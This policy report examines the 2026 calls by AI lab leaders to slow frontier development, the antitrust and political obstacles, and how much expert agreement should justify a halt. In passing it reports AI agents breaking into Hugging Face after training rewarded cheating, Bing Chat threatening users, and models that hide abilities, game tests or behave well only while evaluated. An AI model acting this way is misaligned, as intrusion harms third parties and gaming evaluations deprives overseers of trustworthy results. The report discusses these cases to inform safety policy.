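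According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei ranked possible agreements for the third step by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Agreeing to test models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still. Amodei compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each side keep its deterrent. The analogy is imperfect because inspectors can count missiles, but a country could improve an algorithm without outsiders noticing.

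Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei within a day, according to Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Sam Altman of OpenAI called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would use them too. He also said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale of shares to the public. Elon Musk of xAI agreed that AI should slow down. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had already supported having the ability to slow down, as Google researcher Stephanie Chan noted in a comment on the employees' statement. Of these leaders, only Altman is reported to have promised to adopt a specific part of Amodei's plan.

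### The antitrust problem

Amodei asked the US government for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety. American law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce, and a promise among rivals to hold back better models closely resembles such an agreement. Felstead (2026) had raised this problem in June in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, after Anthropic suggested a coordinated and verified pause.

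Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional society's rule against competitive bidding by engineers. The society had argued that low bids would lead to unsafe structures, but the court said such arguments should be made to Congress.

Altman welcomed federal standards but said that OpenAI did not have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. Antitrust law allows a company to slow down by itself or copy a rival's public commitment, as long as it makes no agreement with the rival. But each company can then change its mind when a competitor pulls ahead. Antitrust law helps explain why companies did not agree among themselves to slow down, but not why the government failed to require it, since companies that obey a legal limit are not conspiring.

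### Washington's answer

On 8 September, before Amodei's essay appeared, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, adding that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters".

Trump answered the chief executives on 13 September, while in Ireland. He said that the United States was ahead of China, that he wanted to keep it there, and that "whoever wins with AI wins". He said "we can put guardrails", but complained of "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen" (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). The next day he said that he was not playing down the risk (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing*, 2026). He also said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*).

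Congress, divided on AI regulation, did not intervene. Garekar judged that neither major safety legislation nor global cooperation was likely before a serious incident. On 29 September Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the order as the start of "The Era of Super Intelligence", although the executives had asked to approach superintelligence more slowly.

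Bessent's reasoning resembles Truman's in 1950, when Truman asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb and treated the answer as decisive. It is a reasonable objection to the United States stopping alone, but a weaker one to Amodei's proposal, which let American companies keep moving forward and also sought an agreement with China. Amodei argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. That depends on how large the American lead is and whether Chinese companies could copy what American ones had already done, and he could not guarantee either.

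### What Americans wanted

Most voters seem to have agreed more with the executives than with the president. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll published on 18 September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They were optimistic about scientific advances but concerned about jobs, and were more pessimistic than optimistic overall.

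The poll came out within a week of Amodei's essay and heavy news coverage, so people may have been unusually anxious when they answered. It also doesn't show how much they would give up for slower progress or whether they would vote on it, and a president can easily ignore an opinion that most people hold weakly. German opponents of nuclear power had spent decades building a movement and a party before Fukushima, and a state election was days away when Merkel closed the reactors. Americans worried about AI had no comparable organisation in September 2026.

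### International efforts

Governments had been discussing AI safety for years before these warnings, but no international agreement required anyone to stop. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised to define intolerable levels of risk and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. These were a form of halt criteria, but the commitments were voluntary and each company chose its own thresholds. At the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign even a general declaration on AI that dozens of other countries, including China, supported.

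UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for global governance of AI since 2023. He can convene governments but cannot compel them, and a framework without the United States and China would not cover most frontier development.

China had made its own proposals in July 2025. It published an action plan for global AI governance, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a new international organisation for cooperation on AI at a conference in Shanghai.

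China offered to cooperate on rules, not to slow down, and its plan promoted AI development and use as well as safety. Still, Bessent was only predicting how China would respond to an American slowdown, and the way to test his prediction is to propose a mutual slowdown that both sides can check. Fermi and Rabi wanted Truman to make that kind of offer to the Soviet Union in 1949, but he never did.

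### Limits based on perplexity

With no help coming from Washington, the companies began to discuss limits that they could adopt themselves. In November Pachocki proposed basing them on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). If it gave the tokens that actually followed the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ, then

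loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

perplexity = *e*^loss

A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better predictions and usually a more capable model. Each company would commit not to pass a given limit until it could understand and monitor its models' behaviour well enough. Because companies would adopt the limits individually, the scheme might also avoid some of the antitrust problem.

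On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put the idea more broadly. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they wanted to limit "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", but called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, writes that companies would have to show adequate safeguards before each increase in capability.

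Anthropic's chief science officer replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures, of a kind that companies rarely share, and offered to collaborate. But Kaplan pointed out that perplexity describes a model before reinforcement learning and so misses much of what makes it capable. Companies could also game the measure easily, and limiting it would push them to do more reinforcement learning.

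The Hugging Face incident supports Kaplan's point. OpenAI found that complicated forms of cheating had become more common during a reinforcement-learning run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the incident, and that the training had rewarded them. A limit on perplexity would not have detected any of this.

These limits are nevertheless the closest thing yet to the halt criteria that the 2023 forum post asked for. People who build frontier models were discussing a measurable property, fixed in advance, that would require them to stop until they met a condition. The limits also put the burden of proof on the developer. But perplexity measures capability, not danger, the companies would judge the adequacy of their own safeguards, and no government backed the limits.

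### Should anyone believe the companies?

Sceptics doubted the companies' sincerity for several reasons. Calling a product dangerously powerful also advertises it. When Anthropic warned about recursive self-improvement in June, Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology wrote that the big companies were all joining a "hype train", Scientific American reported. A shared limit on the pace of AI development might also preserve the leaders' positions. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, said technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

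The warnings harmed the companies' business to some extent. AI shares fell in the week after Amodei's essay, while both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares at valuations above a trillion dollars. OpenAI postponed its sale and left its largest training run on hold, which a company would not normally do for an advertising campaign. But both companies kept developing and selling frontier models, so they had not yet given up nearly as much as they were asking the whole industry to give up.

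Knowing a company's motives helps us judge how far to trust its word, but not whether the danger is real. DuPont's decision to abandon CFCs was convincing in 1988 partly because independent scientists had already measured the damage. The AI companies hold most of the relevant evidence, so embedded evaluators may be the most useful part of Amodei's plan.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was an early test of such access. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. The concern is fair, because publishing methods for faster AI research would undermine a slowdown. But without that evidence, readers have to trust METR, much as they would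 otherwise have to trust Anthropic. This is still an improvement, because METR can disclose that a company has removed something and whether METR's findings depend on it.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has since proposed regularly publishing figures on how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the company's AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations monitor these figures. If other companies did the same, a government could at least see whether development was speeding up without relying on an executive's essay.

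### Why no binding halt followed

The companies asked for a slowdown, tools to bring one about, and permission to coordinate. They never asked for a halt, which is the simplest reason that none followed. Martin attributes this limited request partly to fatalism in the industry, where many believe that somebody will eventually build any technology that is possible. But the limited request cannot fully explain why no halt followed, because Trump rejected the slowdown too.

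Distrust of the companies only partly explains the administration's response. Garekar reports that Trump and his allies dismissed the concerns as overblown or self-serving, and David Sacks had accused Anthropic of seeking "regulatory capture" a year earlier. But in June the administration had taken about a day to act on a private warning from Amazon that foreigners might misuse an American model, so officials were evidently willing to believe a company about that kind of risk.

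Experts were also still divided. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about technology, told Scientific American in response to Anthropic's June warning that he did not "really see the cause for concern". A survey reported in November found that more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, but Trump had answered two months earlier. The outcome is consistent with the forum post's claim that governments wait for expert agreement, but it is weak support because the officials gave other reasons and had acted in June without a consensus.

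Competition with China is the explanation that best fits the record. Trump and Bessent both gave it as their reason, and staying ahead was served by restricting foreigners' access to Anthropic's models in June as well as by refusing to slow American companies down in September. The government also had an economic reason not to slow them down. Martin cites a projection that investment in AI could reach 2.5 percent of American GDP in 2027.

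How much competition matters depends on how seriously officials take the danger. In the simplified race described at the start of this report, a state does better to race whenever it thinks the risk of losing control is close to zero, however terrible the loss would be. Trump said that the things people warned of "won't happen". On that view, racing China does not make anyone less safe, and no proposal to share the burden of slowing down could be attractive. Bessent did not deny the danger, but he said China would not stop. Stronger expert agreement about loss of control might change Trump's answer, whereas Bessent would need evidence that China would keep to a deal.

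## How much agreement a government should wait for

Governments have halted technologies while experts disagreed, and have carried on when experts agreed, but this record does not show which decisions were right. Waiting for more agreement about AI makes a government less likely to halt a technology that would have turned out safe, but more likely to let development continue until nobody can undo the harm.

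### The case for waiting

Halting AI development over a false alarm would do considerable harm. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, a reply to the open letter of March 2023, argues that a moratorium would delay benefits in drug development, medical diagnosis and education, including some that nobody can foresee. For a sense of scale, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that more than 3 million researchers now use protein structures predicted by a single AI system, AlphaFold. A halt could leave existing tools in use, but patients would wait longer for new advances.

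Officials also have no reliable figure for the risk to set against these costs. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call AI a "normal technology", argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that estimates of extinction risk are speculation presented as numbers. Insurers can calculate the odds of a house fire from past fires, but there are no past extinctions caused by AI to calculate from, and no tested theory like the one chemists had for ozone. Narayanan and Kapoor add that governments have to set priorities and give little attention to the possibility of alien invasion, for example.

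This is a good argument against false precision, but if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can say that it is low enough to ignore. An official who refuses to use any number still has to decide whether to halt development, and letting it continue makes sense only if the risk is fairly small. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to look for policies that help across a wide range of risk estimates, including negligible ones. That rules out a halt, which would have no benefit if the risk were negligible and would still do harm.

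They also argue, according to a review of their work in Jotwell, that even if superintelligence does become dangerous one day, whatever governments do about it now will prove mistargeted. The 2023 letter provides some support for this. Its threshold was GPT-4, which much cheaper models have since surpassed without a catastrophe.

Finally, a halt on weak grounds could discredit later warnings. In *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Alaga and Schuett compare this to the boy who cried wolf. They think the open letter probably contributed to a backlash against concern about catastrophic risks. The letter did not stop any development, so a real halt that proved needless would presumably do more damage. Brookings expected an American moratorium to face an immediate court challenge and then a dispute over whether to extend it. If the government could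 not identify the danger that prompted the halt, it would struggle to say when that danger had passed.

### The case against waiting

The UN panel gives several reasons why proof may come too late, a risk it calls the "evidence dilemma". Developers design most of the safety tests and choose which results government experts see. Models may have memorised the answers to public tests. They also score almost perfectly on a growing number of these tests, so those tests can't distinguish a very capable model from a better one. The panel recommends harder tests in realistic settings, better methods for examining a model's internal workings, and monitoring after release. It considers the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" with these measures.

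The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). When António Guterres launched the preliminary report, he said "the science is here" and told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). He went further than the panel, which lists the effectiveness of AI rules among the subjects on which evidence is still thin.

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, does not expect researchers to settle the main disputes in time. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) estimates a 50 percent chance that AI kills everyone. Irving does not claim the number is precise, and uses it to show how many basic questions remain open about what AI will be able to do, what will motivate it and how people will respond. Irving thinks actions over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome, and wants a pause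 now.

Irving and the two sceptics start from nearly the same premise, that nobody can calculate the risk, but reach opposite conclusions. Ignorance alone does not justify an estimate of 50 percent. Someone with no idea whether aliens will invade would not put the chance that high. To justify a figure near 50 percent, Irving needs positive reasons to expect that AI systems will resist control and succeed, and the sceptics dispute those reasons.

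Waiting also assumes that evidence accumulates fairly, which *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) disputes. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Researchers tend to study whatever is easiest to measure. A technology can also look safe until it suddenly fails, as the space shuttle Challenger did in 1986 after nine successful launches.

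Industries can exploit demands for proof too. Casper and colleagues quote three calls for more evidence without naming the sources, and invite readers to guess them. One comes from a doctor's testimony on tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against climate action, and one from a 2024 letter by members of Congress against an AI bill in California. The quotations are strikingly similar, but people also ask for more evidence when the evidence is weak. Tobacco and fossil fuels make good examples because those warnings proved right. The early fears about recombinant DNA were not borne out, so that example would support asking for more evidence.

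Casper and colleagues make a more specific complaint about conflicts of interest. In 2024 Bommasani and sixteen others published an article calling for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily. Casper and colleagues found that five of the seventeen, including a vice president at Meta, had industry affiliations that the article did not list. A note later added to the article says that some authors had unlisted affiliations but does not name the affiliations.

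Even people who want fast progress have a reason not to wait for a disaster. The Straits Times' *Going faster will only slow AI down* (2026) warns that, without stronger safeguards, a disaster could set off a furious public backlash and regulatory overreaction.

### A threshold for halting

A simple calculation shows how much agreement a government would need on various assumptions. Suppose that a halt costs 1 unit and removes half the risk of a catastrophe. The catastrophe would cost *L* units, and its probability without a halt is *p*. The expected losses are

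without a halt: *p* × *L*

with a halt: 1 + 0.5 × *p* × *L*

so halting pays if *p* is greater than 1 / (0.5 × *L*). If the catastrophe is 50 times as costly as the halt, the threshold is 4 percent.

Now suppose that a share *s* of experts put the probability at 10 percent, the rest put it at 0.1 percent, and officials take the average:

0.1 × *s* + 0.001 × (1 − *s*)

With *L* = 50, this average is above 4 percent when *s* is above about 39 percent. The last column of the table uses a different average, explained below.

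| Cost of catastrophe (*L*) | Threshold probability | Share of worried experts needed, simple average | Share needed, average of log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 1% | 15% |
| 50 | 4% | 39% | 79% |
| 28 | 7.1% | 71% | 92% |
| 20 | 10% | no share is enough | no share is enough |

The right amount of agreement therefore depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with a halt. The 2023 forum post's target of 70 percent would be about right if a catastrophe were 28 times as bad. If it were 20 times as bad (*L* = 20), a halt would only break even, even if every expert put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent.

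If the catastrophe is human extinction, *L* is probably much larger than 50. If a halt costs the world $8 trillion in lost benefits and each of 8 billion lives is valued at a modest $1 million, *L* is 1,000, and a halt is worth its cost even if only one expert in a hundred is worried. Above *L* = 2,000, a halt is worth its cost even if every expert puts the risk at 0.1 percent.

The objection about unreliable estimates is strongest here. When the stakes are this high, the decision depends on whether sceptics put the risk at 0.1 percent or 0.001 percent, and nobody can tell those probabilities apart. If high stakes justified a halt even at such low probabilities, a handful of experts could stop any technology by describing how it might cause extinction. Officials would have to examine the reasons behind the estimates as well as the numbers.

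Real opinion is less neatly divided than in the example. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* reports that 38 percent of respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. That is almost exactly the share needed at *L* = 50. Many of the other respondents gave more than 0.1 percent, so the true average was higher. But the respondents were estimating where AI would eventually lead, whereas a government would have to decide about a particular halt.

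The calculation also rests on several assumptions that could easily fail.

The threshold assumes that the halt works. If other countries carry on and the halt removes only a tenth of the risk, the threshold at *L* = 50 rises from 4 to 20 percent, and no amount of agreement among these experts would justify a halt. Agreement that a halt would reduce the risk therefore matters as much as agreement about the danger.

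**A simple average is the right way to combine experts' estimates.** Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, puts the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6 percent and argues that "means are misleading" when estimates span several orders of magnitude, because a few high values dominate them. One alternative is to convert each probability to odds and average the logarithms. This gives low estimates much more influence, and at *L* = 50 it doubles the share of worried experts needed. The simple average makes more sense if one camp is right and officials don't know which, while averaging the logarithms is easier to defend if each expert has part of the evidence and their estimates scatter around the same true value.

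A hundred expert estimates may contain far less information than a hundred separate investigations would, because many of the experts work for AI companies and most have read one another's arguments. Giving every estimate equal weight assumes that the experts are equally informed, honest and independent.

**The calculation assumes that officials must halt now or never.** Take *L* = 50 again, with experts evenly split and each camp equally likely to be right. Halting now has an expected loss of about 2.26 units, and never halting about 2.53. If officials could wait, learn which camp was right and halt only if it was the worried one, the expected loss would fall to about 1.78. Waiting is therefore better unless the delay destroys more than about two fifths of the halt's effect. Irving in effect denies that officials would learn which camp is right in time. If Irving is correct, they gain nothing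 by waiting.

### Rules that need less agreement

A government that is unsure about a halt can adopt rules that produce evidence. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that process rules should come sooner when understanding is poor. A halt is an extreme form of substantive regulation, so their paper does not support halting AI on thin evidence.

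They list 15 such measures, including requirements that developers register frontier models, submit to independent risk assessments, report incidents and document how they could shut a system down. By their count, the European Union had adopted all but one of these at least in part by February 2025, while the United States had fully adopted only one, a government institute for AI safety. Without a documentation requirement, companies have a reason not to write dangers down, because an opposing lawyer could use the record in court.

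Casper and colleagues consider the objection that these rules would lead to heavier ones. They reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is the purpose of evidence-based policy. They probably understate the cost of extra paperwork by calling it negligible, especially for small companies, but it is tiny compared with the cost of a halt.

A government can also prepare for a halt before deciding whether to order one. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes "capability restraint", the ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it, from progress in safety and the ability to evaluate risk. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes independently. Locating AI chips or passing a law that lets an agency stop a training run costs much less than stopping every training run, so these steps should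 require less agreement. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for this kind of preparation.

### What the law requires: the leaded petrol case

American judges faced a similar question in the 1970s. In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol in stages. The Clean Air Act let the agency regulate fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. Ethyl Corporation and other manufacturers of lead additives sued, arguing that the agency had to prove that lead from petrol was harming people. That was hard to prove because people also absorb lead from food, water and old paint, and nobody could determine exactly how much came from each source.

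The manufacturers first won before a panel of three judges. In March 1976 the full federal appeals court in Washington reversed the decision by five votes to four, in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*. The majority held that to endanger people means to threaten them with harm, so the agency did not have to wait for actual harm. The majority would not demand "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect" where a law is precautionary and the evidence is at the frontiers of knowledge. It also held that a lower probability can justify action if the harm would be greater, which is the trade-off between *p* and *L* in the calculation.

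Later evidence supported EPA. The average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, as refiners used less lead. In 1977 Congress wrote the court's approach into the Clean Air Act, using the phrase "may reasonably be anticipated," which also governed CFCs.

The case still limits what officials can do. The majority said the agency could not act on hunches or wild guesses, and EPA had studies of how lead poisons people and how much of it reached the air. The Supreme Court was stricter in 1980, when it struck down a workplace limit on benzene because the regulator had not first shown a significant risk. Most importantly, Congress had already given EPA power over fuel additives. Brookings found no federal or state body with clear authority to stop the training of large AI systems, and the 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models relied on export controls,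 which don't cover training by Americans inside the United States. Congress could fill this gap by passing a law with the 1977 wording.

*Ethyl* allows a government to act without proof, and Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law obliges it to. They regard the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law, and conclude that, because of the right to life, states must reduce the risk of extinction from AI even without scientific certainty. They acknowledge that lawyers still debate what the principle requires. Even if they are right, a government could meet this duty in many ways without halting AI development.

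### Making developers show that AI is safe

Under *Ethyl*, a regulator still has to identify a danger. The *Statement on Superintelligence* would remove that requirement by prohibiting superintelligence until there was both broad scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support.

This would give a worried minority much more power. Suppose "broad" means 70 percent. If 31 percent of experts thought superintelligence was too dangerous, they could keep the prohibition in place. The same 31 percent would be far too few to start a halt under the 2023 forum post's rule.

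Governments already put the burden of proof on developers in some other industries. Drug companies and aircraft makers have to satisfy a regulator before they sell anything, but the UN panel notes that AI has no comparable system of independent assessment. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

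Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, objected that the statement was too vague to turn into policy. It is vague about who counts as an expert, how large a majority must be to qualify as broad, and how anyone would measure public support. A company could also say it was building a very good research assistant rather than superintelligence.

A deeper problem is that developers may have no way to meet the standard. A drug company can give a new medicine to a few volunteers before millions take it. Superintelligence has no obvious equivalent of that small trial, so researchers would have to predict its behaviour from weaker systems, and they may never agree that such predictions are reliable. Supporters can answer that nobody should build superintelligence if it can't be shown to be safe. That position is consistent, but it means the prohibition could last for a very long time, and the draft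 treaty anticipates that it might take decades.

How convincing this is depends on what the prohibition covers. If it stopped only superintelligence and left most other AI in use, the world would lose less, and a high standard of proof would be easier to justify. But companies are now pursuing superintelligence by improving the general-purpose models they sell, so a prohibition would have to stop much of that work well before anyone reached superintelligence.

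### Can researchers agree on halt criteria in advance?

There is some evidence that experts can reach broad agreement. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, of whom 93 percent agreed that laboratories should pause development "if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected". That is well above the 2023 forum post's 70 percent, though the sample was small. But "sufficiently" is undefined, so someone who would stop at the first sign of deception and someone who would stop only after an attempted takeover could both agree.

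More specific criteria each have a weakness:

| Possible criterion | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training uses more than a set amount of computation | Inspectors can estimate it | It does not measure danger |
| Tests show that a model *can* do something dangerous, such as copy itself to other computers | It concerns danger directly | The model or its developer may hide the ability |
| A model resists control outside a test | It is hard to dismiss | It may come too late |
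| The developer cannot show adequate safeguards | The developer has to produce the evidence | Somebody has to decide what is adequate |

The draft treaty uses the first kind. It would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The limit is deliberately low because, as the draft acknowledges, nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model. The open models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B used about four and five times that limit. The treaty would also restrict some research, because algorithms keep improving. Brookings thought violations of a moratorium would be nearly impossible to detect, since data and computing power have so many lawful uses. According to the treaty, however, inspectors can find and monitor the thousands of expensive, specialised chips that frontier training needs.

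Criteria based on behaviour are closer to what people fear, but harder to word. In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western researchers, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, met in Beijing and agreed on several red lines. One was that no AI system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm. Two people who had both accepted this wording in 2024 could disagree in good faith about whether OpenAI's agents crossed the line when they broke into Hugging Face, because the agents did little lasting damage but may well have been *able* to do more.

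Demonstrations could settle some of these disputes. The 2023 forum post expressed the hope that laboratories would show lethal properties in small, harmless systems. But a demonstration may have to be dangerous to convince anyone. Alaga and Schuett compare some tests to gain-of-function research, because the tester tries to draw out behaviour that people fear, such as seeking power. They also think safety research is more valuable on real models that pose real dangers than on toy models.

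Irving told 80,000 Hours that an AI system taking over the world would be about equally bad if it were only roleplaying. This is a good reason to base criteria on what a system does and not on its motives, even though sceptics often say that a model which misbehaves in a test is only playing a role. Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one, because a model that recognises the test may behave well only while it lasts. Demonstrations can therefore help critics show danger much more than they can help developers show safety.

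### Pausing when a model fails a test

Alaga and Schuett worked out how a halt based on tests could operate:

1. Developers or outside auditors test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it and similar models.
3. Other developers learn of the result and pause similar work.
4. Researchers find out why the model failed and add safeguards.
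5. Work resumes once the model meets a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

The scheme could be voluntary, contractual or required by law. The proposal is for a single auditor to cover all the leading companies in the near term. Every company would then face the same tests, and the antitrust problem might be smaller because competitors would not have to make agreements with one another. The eventual aim is a legal requirement.

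They did not say what should count as failure, and called that decision one of the most important and most difficult parts of their scheme. A high threshold could miss a dangerous model, and a low one would cause repeated false alarms. Companies have since set their own thresholds, but the UN panel points out that nobody outside the companies verifies them.

Any fixed threshold also gives people a reason to manipulate it. Developers could train a model to pass the tests without making it safer, or release a different version from the one the auditor examined. A company that had fallen behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up. If researchers kept improving algorithms during a pause, the first models after it could be much more capable than the last ones before it. Alaga and Schuett suggest keeping some tests secret, changing them often and checking that the released model matches the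 tested one. Keeping tests secret makes cheating harder, but also makes it harder for other scientists to check whether an alarm is justified.

A usable criterion would have to specify the test, the result that counts as failure, who judges it and what work must stop. Researchers might agree on these for one narrow danger, such as a model copying itself to outside computers, long before they agree on a general definition of a lethal system. The rule should also set out what happens while a result is in dispute. Rasser proposes that an emergency order lapse unless an agency confirms the danger within 30 days, which seems reasonable for a product already on sale. A training run that might produce something impossible to recall could instead stay paused until the auditor clears it.
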